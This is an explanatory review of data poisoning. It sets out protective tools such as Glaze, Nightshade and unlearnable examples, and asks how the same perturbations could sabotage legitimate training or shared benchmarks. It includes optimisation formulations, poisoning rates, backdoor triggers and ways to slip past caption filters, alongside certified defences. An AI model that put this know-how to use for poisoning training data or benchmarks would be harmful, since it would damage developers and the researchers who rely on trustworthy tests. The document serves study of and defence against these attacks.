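# Data poisoning as protection and as sabotage: the risk to legitimate AI training and shared benchmarks

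## Poisoning as protection and as sabotage

Data poisoning is the alteration of training data so that a machine-learning model trained on it learns something its maker did not intend. Security researchers have long treated it as an attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known example to 2006, when it was used against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Since about 2020, other researchers have built poisoning tools for people who want to stop or punish companies that train on their photographs, drawings or code without permission. This protective poisoning uses the same methods as the attacks, so somebody could turn it against a model whose maker has every right to the data, or against the public tests researchers use to compare models. The seriousness of that risk depends on some details of how models learn.

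### How changed data changes a model

A program that sorts photographs into ten kinds of object may contain millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less random. During training, the program guesses a label for a photograph, and a formula called the loss measures how far the guess is from the supplied label. The training procedure then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After many rounds, most guesses are right. Nobody writes down what a cat looks like, so the parameters come to reflect whatever regularities in the pictures happen to predict the label "cat", including some that no person would notice.

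Image generators learn in a similar way from pictures with captions. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which one part reduces a picture to a list of numbers, called its features, and another part predicts those features from the caption. Training brings the predictions closer to the actual features. When a user later types a request, the system predicts features for it and decodes them into a new picture.

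So a poisoner can alter either the label or caption, or the picture itself. In a picture, a perturbation (a small change to a data item, usually too faint for people to notice) can shift the features a long way.

Researchers measure what a model has learnt with a benchmark, a shared set of tasks and reference answers that sometimes includes training data. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has one set of pictures for training and a separate set for testing. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) used it to show how much perturbing the training pictures can reduce a model's accuracy. A standard network trained on the ordinary pictures labelled 94.8% of the test pictures correctly. The same kind of network trained on perturbed copies of those pictures labelled 19.9% correctly, where random guessing would give 10%. Both networks were tested on the same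 unperturbed pictures.

### Availability, single concepts and backdoors

That collapse is a case of availability poisoning, which lowers a model's general performance. NIST gives a simpler example from the history of spam filters. Attackers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail and put it into the training data. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and flagged more legitimate messages. If this happens often enough, people switch the filter off.

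Poisoning can also spoil a single concept and leave most of the model unaffected. In a November 2023 interview with the journalist Jon Keegan (*Meet Nightshade*), Shawn Shan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, described the simplest version, in which someone posts a picture of a cat with the description "a picture of a dog". If enough of these pairs get into an image generator's training data, people who ask for a dog will get something like a cat.

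A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. In the 2017 experiment that NIST credits as the first of its kind, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. A backdoored model performs normally on all other inputs, so an ordinary test will not expose it. Availability poisoning is much easier to notice because, as NIST points out, it lowers the standard performance measures.

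### The protective tools

Five pieces of work come up again and again in this field, and between them they use all of these kinds of poisoning.

*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) is designed to let people post photographs of themselves without helping strangers build a face-recognition system that could identify them. A user runs the tool on each photograph before posting it, and a recogniser trained on the results learns the wrong features for that person. The protection depends on users treating most online photographs of themselves, which is hard when friends, employers and newspapers post pictures too.

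Huang and colleagues followed in January 2021 with unlearnable examples, which are data perturbed so that a model trained on them performs badly on ordinary data. They too had personal pictures such as selfies in mind. The perturbation brings the loss on each picture close to zero in advance, which leaves almost no error for training to correct.

Sun, Du and colleagues (2021) designed *CoProtector* to protect program code after the release of GitHub Copilot, a code-writing assistant trained on public code regardless of its licence. It adds two kinds of poison to a code repository. One scrambles names, statements and comments so that a model learns less from them. The other plants a backdoor that works as a watermark, so that the owner can later query a suspect model and gather evidence that it trained on the code. Each poisoned repository also carries an open notice that it is poisoned.

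Glaze and Nightshade, both from 2023, are tools for artists from the Chicago group that made Fawkes. Glaze protects an individual artist's style. A mimic could use about 20 of an artist's works to adapt a public image generator to imitate that artist, in under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. If those works have been treated with Glaze, the generator produces a recognisably different style. Nightshade targets large general-purpose generators. Shan, Ding and colleagues (*Nightshade*, 2023) built it to spoil chosen concepts for every user of a model whose developer had automatically collected the treated pictures from the web.

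The makers of poisoning tools justify them on the grounds that nobody could enforce an owner's refusal to have work used for training. A website can list the pages that automated collectors should leave alone, and some developers kept opt-out lists, but Shan and colleagues observed in the Nightshade paper that compliance was voluntary, that smaller companies had no incentive to comply, and that violations could not be reliably detected. Lawsuits take years and are hard to enforce across borders. Artists could stop posting their work, but they would lose their main way of finding customers. In the survey for Glaze, over 95% of the artists posted work online. Of those, 53% had cut back or expected to, and 55% of that group thought doing so would significantly harm their careers.

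Sun and colleagues wrote that a warning notice is easy to ignore as long as ignoring it is neither traceable nor harmful. CoProtector's watermark is meant to make ignoring the notice traceable, and its scrambled code is meant to make it harmful. The Nightshade team described a similar aim in a statement quoted by MediaNama (2024), saying the goal was "not to break models" but to raise the cost of unlicensed training until buying a licence looked like the better deal.

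### The same transformation from the other side

*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) surveys work of this sort and groups it under one idea, a reversal of roles. In security research, the person who perturbs the data is the adversary and the model's operator is the victim. The survey calls the data owner the "protector" and the operator of the unwanted system the "adversary", and the model's failure becomes the goal instead of the harm. The Fawkes paper had already openly called its users the "attackers" and the trackers the "targets".

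The survey's template for a preventive tool is short. The owner replaces an item x with an altered version x̃ that meets two conditions:

d(x, x̃) ≤ ε  and  F(g(x̃)) ≠ y

Here d measures how different the two versions look and ε is a small limit, so the first condition keeps the item useful to people. In the second, g is whatever happens to the file after release, such as compression or cleaning, F is the unwanted system, and y is the output its operator wants. Neither condition has a term for consent. Only the word "unwanted" implies it, and that word describes F from the owner's point of view. A training run with a signed licence for every picture could fail in the same way.

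Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reach much the same conclusion in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*. They describe unlearnable data as conceptually similar to availability poisoning, differing mainly in intent, and warn that people could exploit unlearnable data for anti-competitive or malicious ends.

In The Week's *Nightshade* article, Nightshade's creator likened the tool to hot sauce that you put in your own lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge. Putting the same sauce in a colleague's lunch, or in a pot that the whole office shares, would be sabotage. Whether perturbing data is protection or sabotage likewise depends on who applied the perturbation, whose data it was, and whether the trainer had permission to use it. A photographer who perturbs her own pictures before a scraper takes them is protecting herself. If she sells a licence for those pictures and delivers the perturbed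 files without saying so, she has harmed a customer. A rival firm that perturbs copies of other people's pictures and uploads them to a public collection has no claim to be protecting anything. The files could be identical in all three cases, so a trainer who looks only at the files cannot tell the cases apart. CoProtector's notice helps because a trainer who respects it never takes in the poison, but an invisible perturbation on a picture that has been copied from site to site carries no such warning.

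Some uses fall between protection and sabotage. Keegan raised one that the Nightshade paper proposes, in which a company makes a generator draw Tesla cars whenever somebody asks for luxury cars. Shan replied that there might be "some collateral damage" from what certain companies did with the tool, and thought it worth accepting because artists had so little power. The likelihood of that damage is a more technical question than the legal and ethical dispute over whether to accept it.

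### What a saboteur needs

A saboteur needs a way into the victim's data, enough poison to matter, and poison that survives filtering.

An owner and a saboteur differ most in the access they need. The owner only has to wait to be scraped, whereas the saboteur has to reach a particular victim. Web scraping makes this fairly easy. LAION, a widely used public collection, holds 5 billion images from 3 billion web pages, and its compilers screened out little beyond very short or poorly matched captions. NIST notes that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training. The Nightshade experiments accordingly assumed an attacker who could add some captioned pictures to the training data and run an open-source model, but had no other access to the victim's training pipeline (the steps from collecting and filtering data to training and testing the model).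 *AI Integrity* (2026) adds that some of the data for post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour, is also public, and that attackers could manipulate the feedback developers gather from users. These methods don't work against a hospital that trains on its own scans, where the saboteur would have to go through an employee or a supplier, or break in.

The amount of poison needed depends on the aim, and is usually measured by the poisoning rate, the share of a dataset that is poisoned. Earlier work on classifiers, which Shan and colleagues cite in the Nightshade paper, put the necessary rate above 5% for backdoors and at about 20% for general damage. Even 1% of a billion-image collection is ten million pictures. The collapse on CIFAR-10 came after Huang and colleagues had perturbed the whole training set. With CoProtector, a 10% rate cut accuracy by only 7.3%,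 but 0.1% was enough to plant a watermark that its owner could verify. Corrupting a single concept takes even less, because the poison is diluted only by other pictures of that concept, and even "dog" accounts for only about 0.1% of the images in a typical collection. According to The Blaze, Ben Zhao, who leads the Nightshade project, thinks malicious users would find it difficult to do real damage to large models trained on billions of items. That seems more persuasive for general performance than for a single concept, although his own team found that attacks on enough separate concepts add up to general damage.

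The poison must then survive the trainer's processing. Trainers compress and resize pictures, discard those whose captions do not fit, and may apply purification, which means processing data to remove a perturbation before training. Shan told Keegan that mislabelled cat pictures are "fairly easy to remove". According to NIST, data cleaning works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data, so adding more poison also makes it easier to remove. Zhang and colleagues stress that a perturbation is fixed when it is released, while the trainer then has the file and unlimited attempts to defeat it.

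If a company detects an artist's poisoned pictures and drops them, Shan said, "we also win", because the pictures stay out of the model. A saboteur gains almost nothing if the poison is dropped. An experiment showing that a filter works can therefore be good news for a legitimate trainer without hurting the artist.

### The model and the test that judges it

Poisoning can also target benchmarks. NIST lists control of test data among the capabilities that poisoning attacks can use, and its effects differ from those of corrupting training data. Suppose somebody tampers with the copy of CIFAR-10 that most people download. If the training pictures are perturbed, every model trained on them gets worse, and scores on the clean test pictures fall, probably far enough for people to investigate. If instead the reference answers in the test set are wrong, the models are as good as before but their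 scores are false, because correct answers lose marks and answers that happen to match the errors gain them.

Scores can also mislead when the test itself is unchanged. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, lets a model score well on questions it has in effect already seen. It is often accidental, but someone could cause it deliberately. An adversarial benchmark, one built or altered to serve an attacker's aim, could also supply poisoned training data to everyone who trusts its name. Detecting availability poisoning also depends on a reliable test, because the usual sign is a drop in test scores.

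### What different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, but real training seldom meets all of them. Laboratory experiments use real models, but the researchers usually poison the data and train on it themselves. Such experiments can show how much poisoned data is enough to affect a model and whether it survives the filters the researchers tried. They don't test whether an outsider could get the data into a developer's training set.

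The Fawkes team also tested its method on face-recognition services it did not control, from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. The team itself supplied the treated photographs as training data, and the services then failed every time to recognise untreated photographs of the same person.

A real-world incident would show access, quantity and survival together. It would also be hard to recognise, because the perturbations are designed to be invisible, a model can perform poorly for many reasons, and developers, as Shan complained to Keegan, say little about what they do. Nightshade was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days, which shows demand for the tool but not how many treated pictures reached a training set or what happened to them there.

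Zhang and colleagues grade the evidence for protective tools as laboratory, external (tests on systems or people outside the authors' control) or operational (sustained use), and find that it rarely goes beyond the laboratory. They credit Glaze with external evaluation but list Nightshade only as having an application scenario. Most of the tools have also been tested only against opponents who adapted little or not at all. Such tests probably overstate how well the tools protect, and for the same reason may overstate what a saboteur could do with them against a trainer who was looking for poison.

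## What theory says about when protective poisoning damages a model

A poisoner has to choose the perturbations before the victim trains, but only the trained model shows whether they worked. Researchers therefore write the task as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. Let xᵢ be a training picture, yᵢ its label, δᵢ the perturbation added to it and θ the model's parameters. The loss is ℓ, and f(x; θ) is the model's guess for picture x. The poisoner looks for perturbations that

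maximise the average of ℓ(f(x; θ̂), y) over clean data,

where θ̂ is the θ that minimises Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ), and ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i.

In the inner problem, the trainer fits the model to the perturbed pictures as well as possible. The poisoner's outer problem is to choose perturbations that make the fitted model fail on unaltered pictures. Most experiments set the limit ε to 8/255, so each colour value in a picture can change by at most eight steps on its scale of 0 to 255. The labels stay correct, so checking them does not reveal the poisoning.

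Nobody solves this problem exactly for a deep network. The poisoner would have to retrain the model to test each small change to the perturbations, and an outsider seldom knows what kind of model the victim will use. Researchers instead train their own surrogate model to stand in for the victim's, and they pursue a simpler aim. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe the two usual aims, which are minimizing or maximizing the training loss.

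Computing perturbations on a surrogate makes them only slightly less effective. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on one collection of photographs, ImageNet, and added them to another, CIFAR-10. Three kinds of network trained on the altered images reached about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. A saboteur may therefore not need the victim's model or the rest of the victim's data.

### Error-minimising and error-maximising noise

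The perturbation that Huang and colleagues introduced, error-minimising noise, comes from a problem in which the model and the perturbation work towards the same end:

minimise over θ the sum of [ the minimum over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ].

The procedure trains the surrogate for a few steps, adjusts every perturbation to lower the surrogate's loss further, and repeats until the surrogate makes hardly any mistakes on the perturbed pictures. The formula does not include accuracy on clean pictures. The method instead assumes that a model that reaches a low loss this easily will have learned little of use.

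The reasoning behind the bet is easiest to see in the loss that most classifiers use, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. During training, the push on the correct label's score is proportional to 1 − p. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, the push is 0.5. If the perturbation has already raised that probability to 0.99, the push is 0.01, and the model learns a fiftieth as much from the picture.

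This account omits that the victim's model starts with random parameters, so its loss is high at first even on perturbed pictures. To lower the loss, the model learns to predict labels from the perturbation.

Error-maximising noise goes the other way. The poisoner first trains a surrogate on clean data, fixes its parameters at θ_c, and then looks for perturbations that

maximise Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ_c), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

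Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) point out in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* that this problem has only one level, because the surrogate never changes. Solving it uses the ordinary method for fooling a trained model, applied to training images.

Huang and colleagues found that error-maximising noise protected data poorly. The network learned almost as usual when each picture had its own noise. Learning collapsed when all pictures of a class shared the same noise, but a trainer who stopped early could still get 50% accuracy. They had adjusted the noise over 20 rounds. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that later researchers used 250 rounds, and that the noise then also ruined training. In a comparison in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a network trained on this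 kind of adversarial poison scored 11.2% on CIFAR-10's clean test pictures, against 24.2% for one trained on error-minimising noise.

Error-maximising noise can do more damage than error-minimising noise, probably because it teaches the model something false, while error-minimising noise only draws the model's learning away from the images' content. If a good classifier labels a perturbed picture of a cat as a dog, the picture must contain some features that usually go with dogs. A new model trained on that picture with its original label, "cat", learns to associate those features with cats.

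### Why a faint perturbation can outweigh the picture

The most common explanation of unlearnable examples is that the perturbation gives the model a shortcut. A linear classifier multiplies each number in a picture by a weight, adds up the results for each class and picks the class with the highest total. Items are linearly separable by class if some choice of weights sorts all of them correctly. Work from 2022 that Zhu and colleagues cite found that the perturbations in unlearnable examples are typically linearly separable, though the underlying photographs are not. A network can then label every training picture correctly from the perturbation alone.

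Changes too faint to see can do this because their effects add up across the picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose the perturbation moves every number by 8/255 in the direction that raises one class's total, and all the weights are +1 or −1. That total then rises by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. If the picture's own values vary independently by about 0.25, their variations mostly cancel and shift the total by only about 14. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs vary together, so the cancellation is less complete, but a perturbation pattern that changes quickly from pixel to pixel restores much of it.

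One method that Liu and colleagues tested supports this account because it works without a surrogate. It draws a random pattern for each class, enlarges it to the size of a picture and adds it to the pictures in that class. Processing all of CIFAR-10 this way takes 2.5 seconds. A network trained on the result scored 23.9% on clean pictures, about the same as with error-minimising noise (24.8%), which took nearly half an hour to compute.

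Liu and colleagues' own method uses a linear classifier as its surrogate to find a perturbation from which the classifier can predict the label, while leaving the rest of the picture looking equally likely to belong to any class. Computing the perturbations took 41 seconds, and the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-18, fell from 92.1% to 12.8%. They then added the perturbations at random to clean test pictures. The network gave 96.4% of these the perturbation's label, whatever the photograph showed.

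They also argue that such data makes the whole network behave more like a linear classifier, which makes it less able to learn complicated features. They tested this indirectly, using a well-known attack on finished models that shifts every pixel of a test picture by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the model's loss. Because the attack takes a single straight step, it works best on models that are close to linear. When half the training data was perturbed, the weakest version of the attack reduced the network's accuracy by 44.4 points, compared with 28.0 points for a network trained on the clean half alone. The seven other poisoning methods they tried also made the drop in accuracy larger, by between 9.6 and 25.4 points at that strength. Vulnerability to one attack is only a proxy for linearity, and a network may become fragile for other reasons, but the agreement across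 eight quite different methods is still good evidence for their argument.

Zhu and colleagues think the shortcut account is incomplete. If deep networks learned only a linear shortcut, they should do about as well as linear classifiers trained on the same data. But linear classifiers trained on unlearnable examples still classify over 30% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while deep networks can fall to 10%. Some effective perturbations are also not linearly separable. One type, which builds each pixel's noise from that of its neighbours, is harder to separate linearly than clean pictures are, yet it still reduced a network's accuracy to 17.4%. A trainer who screens data for linear separability could miss it.

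This counterexample weakens the claim about linear behaviour less, because that claim is about the trained network rather than the perturbation. The same neighbour-based noise increased vulnerability by 25.2 points, one of the largest increases Liu and colleagues measured.

Zhu and colleagues instead propose mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They estimated it between the features a network extracts from clean pictures and those it extracts from poisoned ones. The estimate was 0.71 for clean data, 0.67 with random noise, and between 0.56 and 0.64 for the established poisoning methods. The methods that lowered it most also tended to damage accuracy most, with a rank correlation of 0.78. This seems closer to a description of the damage than a cause of it, and mutual information is hard to estimate for high-dimensional data. It does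 help explain why deeper networks are damaged more. A linear classifier works on the pixels themselves, which the limit ε keeps almost unchanged, whereas each layer of a deep network can amplify a small difference.

The damage also depends on how the victim trains. In adversarial training, the trainer disturbs each picture to raise its loss before the model learns from it. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) explains why this defeats error-minimising noise. The noise makes the loss low for the exact picture the poisoner released, but a small disturbance raises it again and gives the model something to learn. The paper's remedy adds a third level to the poisoner's optimisation problem, so that the loss stays low even after the worst disturbance the poisoner has planned for. In tests by Liu and colleagues, this version held accuracy to 42.8% when the trainer's disturbances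 were limited to 4/255. At 8/255, the model did as well as one trained on clean data.

### Why partial coverage weakens the effect

All of this concerns training sets in which every picture is perturbed. Liu and colleagues also analysed what happens when only a share α of the data is perturbed and the rest is clean. Let L_c be the average loss on the clean pictures and L_u the average loss on the perturbed ones. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, lists how steeply it rises as each parameter increases. One small training step of size η changes the loss on the clean pictures by roughly

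ΔL_c ≈ −η [ (1 − α) ‖∇L_c‖² + α ∇L_c · ∇L_u ].

The first term in the brackets comes from the clean pictures and always lowers their loss. The second depends on the angle between the two gradients. The perturbed pictures help the model learn the clean ones when this second term is positive and hinder it when the term is negative. Liu and colleagues assume that the gradients are at right angles, which makes the second term zero. The model then learns from the clean pictures as it would have without the perturbed ones, but at 1 − α times the speed.

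The assumption holds only for part of training. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, the gradients of clean and perturbed pictures scored between 0.62 and 0.73 at the start. For several methods the score was close to 1 after the first pass through the data, and it took about ten passes for all of them to settle near 0. An early positive score means that the perturbed pictures help a little, so this failure of the assumption does not favour the poisoner. The measurements come from models trained only on perturbed data, whereas the theorem is about mixtures of clean and perturbed data.

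Experiments support this conclusion, at least for the older methods. Huang and colleagues perturbed 80% of CIFAR-10 and still got 86.9% accuracy, slightly more than the 84.3% they got from the clean 20% alone. Liu and colleagues estimated that adding 45,000 perturbed pictures improved a model less than adding 5,000 clean ones would. The models learned very little from the perturbed pictures, but could still learn from the clean ones. When every picture is perturbed, accuracy collapses because the model has no clean ones to learn from.

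Zhang, Sun and colleagues built a perturbation to escape this limit. They started from the Bayes error, the share of mistakes that even the best possible classifier would make because some items could belong to more than one class:

Bayes error = the average over x of [ 1 − the largest probability p(c | x) of any class c ].

Their method shifts each picture's features towards those of other classes, so that the classes overlap. With half of CIFAR-10 perturbed in this way, accuracy was 69.7%. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.2%, and adding pictures with Huang and colleagues' noise to that half gave 92.5%. So the perturbed pictures spoiled what the model would have learned from the clean ones, and the second term of the formula must have been negative for much of training. Dilution protects a trainer when the model learns nothing from the perturbations, but it is much less reliable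 when they mislead the model.

The "provably" in Zhang, Sun and colleagues' title refers to a proof that their procedure never lowers an estimate of the Bayes error. On CIFAR-10, that estimate rose from 0.06 to 0.25. It describes how hard the perturbed pictures are to classify, but the model's users will be classifying clean ones. It also doesn't explain the 28.1% accuracy they measured with every picture perturbed, since an error of 0.25 would still allow 75% accuracy. Their experiments show real damage, but the theorem doesn't imply it.

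### What this means for sabotage

When owners perturb their pictures, the perturbed versions replace clean ones in the training set. If 5,000 of 50,000 pictures are replaced this way and teach the model nothing, the model comes out about as good as one trained on the remaining 45,000. A saboteur who can only add pictures does even less damage, because adding 5,000 useless pictures to 50,000 clean ones only wastes some of the trainer's computing time.

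To lower a model's general performance with pictures of this kind, a saboteur would have to take away most of the clean data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Liu and colleagues, accuracy fell sharply only when more than 80% of the pictures were perturbed, because the clean ones left, fewer than 10,000 small photographs, were too few for the task. The threshold depends on the size of the dataset. Perturbing 80% of a billion pictures would still leave 200 million clean ones.

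Suppose a collection of a million pictures includes 1,000 clean ones of a particular concept, and a saboteur adds 500 poisoned pictures of the same concept. The poisoned pictures make up 0.05% of the collection but a third of the pictures of that concept. If the model learns nothing from them, they do no harm, because the 1,000 clean pictures are still there. Their one-third share matters only if the model learns something false from them, as it does with Nightshade, which gives pictures the features of a different concept.

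How much poisoning matters depends on what the model is for. Suppose that two-thirds of the examples of a concept point to the right answer and one-third to a wrong one, and that nothing else distinguishes them. The −log p loss is then lowest when the model gives the right answer a probability of 2/3. A classifier that always picks the most likely answer would still be right every time, unless the saboteur poisoned more than half the examples. An image generator that draws its outputs in proportion to the probabilities it has learned would be wrong a third of the time. Real models don't follow this simple calculation closely, and experimenters have even found that dilution can strengthen some poisons. But the calculation suggests why a generator would be an easier target than a classifier for somebody who wants to spoil one concept.

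Poison that only stops a model learning from the poisoned data can also do narrow damage if a saboteur controls all the data on one subject. When Huang and colleagues perturbed every picture of a bird in CIFAR-10, the model misclassified nearly all clean pictures of birds but still recognised the other classes. In a larger test, they perturbed all the photographs of 50 people in a face-recognition dataset, under half a percent of the people in it, and left those of the other 10,525 clean. The trained model recognised the 50 in 16% of clean photographs and everyone else in 86%. It could still judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same member of the perturbed group, because it had learned to distinguish faces from the other people's photographs.

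The argument about broad damage does not apply to a small dataset from a single source. Somebody who supplies all of a company's training pictures, or who tampers with the training set that comes with a benchmark, can poison every example. The poison is then diluted only if the trainer mixes in other data.

Protective poisoning may also do damage that a developer would miss by measuring only accuracy on clean pictures. Liu and colleagues trained a network on data of which 10% carried their perturbation. Its accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 92.3%, against 90.8% for a network trained on the clean 90% alone. Under a moderately strong version of the one-step attack, its accuracy fell to 17.4%, while the other network's fell to 23.8%. This difference is modest, comes from one kind of perturbation, and harms nobody unless an attacker tampers with the model's inputs.

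### What can be proved

One line of work gives guarantees about how much a model can learn from protected data, and another about how much harm a limited amount of poison can do.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, put a ceiling on accuracy. They train a surrogate on the protected pictures, make 1,000 copies of it, add random noise to every parameter of each copy, and test the copies on clean pictures. Their theorem extends the result from copies centred on the surrogate to copies centred on any point within a distance η of it. With probability at least q, such a copy does no better than the accuracy found at the quantile

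q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ)

of the original copies. Here σ is the size of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. For q = 0.9, η = 1 and σ = 0.8, q̄ comes to about 0.994, so the ceiling lies near the accuracy of the sixth-best copy in 1,000. If η is much larger relative to σ, the required quantile gets so close to 1 that the sample can't settle it, and the procedure gives no answer.

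At those settings the ceiling was 13.7% for CIFAR-10 and 1.6% for 100 ImageNet classes, both only a little better than guessing. These figures are for fully protected training sets and for ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, far fewer than current image generators have.

A ceiling on what an unauthorised trainer can learn would also guarantee a minimum level of damage to a legitimate one. However, the theorem's 90% is a probability over randomly disturbed copies of a model, which nobody deploys. Wang and colleagues argue that the certified region also includes ordinary training runs, because the parameters from ten such runs differed by only about 0.01 each. Over 11 million parameters, that adds up to a distance of about 33, whereas a typical noisy copy with σ = 0.8 lies about 2,650 from its centre. An ordinary trained model is therefore very different from a typical copy, and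 could easily be among the exceptions that the theorem allows.

Wang and colleagues' own experiments give a more practical reason for doubt. A network trained in the usual way on their protected CIFAR-10 pictures had 11.6% accuracy, which rose to 72.4% after further training on a fifth as many clean pictures as in the original training set. With Huang and colleagues' noise, 5% to 10% of the clean pictures were enough to raise accuracy from around 10% to nearly 80%. A legitimate developer who notices the damage can undo much of it with some trustworthy data. Wang and colleagues add that a small proportion of their protected examples in a clean dataset will not hinder authorised training, and that owners could give licensed users the perturbations so that those users can remove them.

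Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, approach the matter from the victim's side. They ask how far a poisoner could push a model by altering, removing or replacing at most n training items. Trying every possible poisoned dataset is hopeless, so they keep track of a range for each parameter. At the start, every range is a single value. At each training step, they work out the lowest and highest gradient that any permitted tampering could produce and widen the ranges accordingly:

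new range = [ θ_low − ηΔ_high, θ_high − ηΔ_low ],

where η is again the step size and Δ_low and Δ_high are the bounds on the average gradient. Every model that the poisoner could have brought about lies somewhere within the final ranges. If all models within them label a given picture correctly, no permitted poisoning could have changed that answer. The trainer doesn't have to find the poison or guess its purpose.

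If a poisoner can insert anything, a single item could produce an enormous gradient, so the trainer has to cap each item's contribution to each parameter's gradient at some value κ. In a batch of b items, n planted ones can then add at most nκ/b to the average gradient for each parameter. For example, 10 planted items in a batch of 1,000, with a cap of 0.1, can add at most 0.001 per step.

The guarantee assumes that the poisoner may know, but cannot change, the model's starting parameters, the order of the data or settings such as the learning rate. Under these assumptions the bound is valid for a network of any size, but it can be too loose to be useful. The method takes the worst case for every parameter separately, although the same few items are unlikely to be the worst for all of them at once, and the resulting looseness accumulates with each training step. Sosnin and colleagues report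 that meaningful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data, and that they are weaker for classifiers with many classes than for those with two. Tracking the ranges typically less than doubles the training time. An exact version avoids the looseness, but it is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method for it, and this rules it out for large models.

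Even a tight certificate applies to only one training run. A trainer who retrains with different random initial parameters or a different data order has to compute a new certificate.

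## Experiments on training pipelines

Researchers usually train the victim's model themselves, so they decide which precautions the victim takes. A careful developer filters incoming data, mixes data from several sources and tests a model before releasing it. Few experiments have included all three precautions, and just one of them would probably have prevented the damage from some attacks.

### Partly perturbed training sets

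Mixing sources works well against most unlearnable pictures. Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, tested seven earlier methods on CIFAR-10, mostly with perturbations of up to 25/255, about three times the usual limit. Accuracy on clean test pictures fell from 94.1% to between 8.2% and 21.8% when they perturbed every training picture, but stayed between 86.4% and 93.8% when they perturbed 80% of them.

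One would expect this from the dilution argument, but Yu and Sakuma thought the way poisoners search for perturbations was also a cause. The usual search tries to raise the model's loss on clean pictures. If the victim also has clean pictures, training on them lowers that same loss, which works against the poisoner's aim.

They therefore gave the search a different aim. They first train a deliberately bad model on clean pictures mixed with pictures that carry random wrong labels. They then look for perturbations that

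minimise d(θ̂, θ_bad), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i.

Here θ_bad stands for the bad model's parameters, θ̂ for the parameters the victim would reach by training on the clean and perturbed pictures together, and d for the distance between them. The perturbed pictures keep their correct labels. Repeating the victim's whole training for every adjustment would take far too long, so the method trains both models side by side and adjusts the perturbations after each step to bring their parameters closer.

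The poisoner needs only pictures similar to the victim's clean ones. The table gives the resulting accuracy on clean test pictures, in per cent. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Share perturbed | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 94.1 | 77.4 | 62.1 |
| 40% | 82.7 | 72.0 | 61.0 | 50.6 |
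| 60% | 71.0 | 64.1 | 43.8 | 42.3 |
| 80% | 65.7 | 60.2 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| 100% | 23.2 | 19.4 | 9.4 | 23.7 |

The attack was about as effective whether or not the attacker knew exactly which clean pictures the victim had. It also worked on different types of network. With 40% of CIFAR-10 perturbed, four types scored between 68.7% and 76.9%, compared with more than 90% on clean data.

Partial poisoning can work, but only when much of the data is poisoned and the perturbations are strong. With 20% of CIFAR-10 perturbed, accuracy was still 88.4%. At the usual limit of 8/255, even perturbing 80% of the images left accuracy at 90.9%. A change of 25/255 is about a tenth of the colour scale, which a person comparing the two versions might well notice.

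Yu and Sakuma argue that needing to control 40% of the training data is not excessive for a protective tool. A trainer with enough other data to dilute the owner's pictures below that share would hardly need them. The same requirement is discouraging for a saboteur, who would have to supply 40% of the victim's training data.

The two researchers also tested some defences the victim could use. Common ways of varying the pictures during training changed the results by only a few points when part of the data was clean. One technique, meant to stop a model relying on the most predictive features, lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 57.3% when 40% of the data was perturbed. But when the researchers trained a separate model on each source of data, they identified every poisoned source, because a model trained only on perturbed pictures fails badly on clean ones. This requires an extra training run for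 each source, and a saboteur who could scatter perturbed pictures through several otherwise clean sources would be harder to catch this way.

All these networks started from random parameters. Many developers instead start from a network pretrained on millions of other pictures. Such a network can already distinguish a cat from a dog, so a perturbation that merely hides what is in a picture should harm it less. But further training might still teach it to rely on the perturbation, and experiments that start from random parameters cannot show which effect is stronger.

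### Nightshade

Shan and colleagues attacked pretrained models with poison that teaches a generator something false. They started with plain mislabelling. They trained one of their target generators from scratch on a million captioned pictures, with an average of 2,260 clean pictures related to each concept they attacked. After they added 500 mislabelled pictures, 77% of the images the generator produced for the attacked concept no longer showed it, and with 1,000 this rose to 92%. An automatic classifier judged the images, and human raters put the failure rates slightly higher. Unpoisoned generators failed less than 8% of the time.

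A standard filter that checks whether captions fit their pictures caught 89% of the mislabelled pairs. Nightshade therefore makes poisoned pictures that visibly match their captions.

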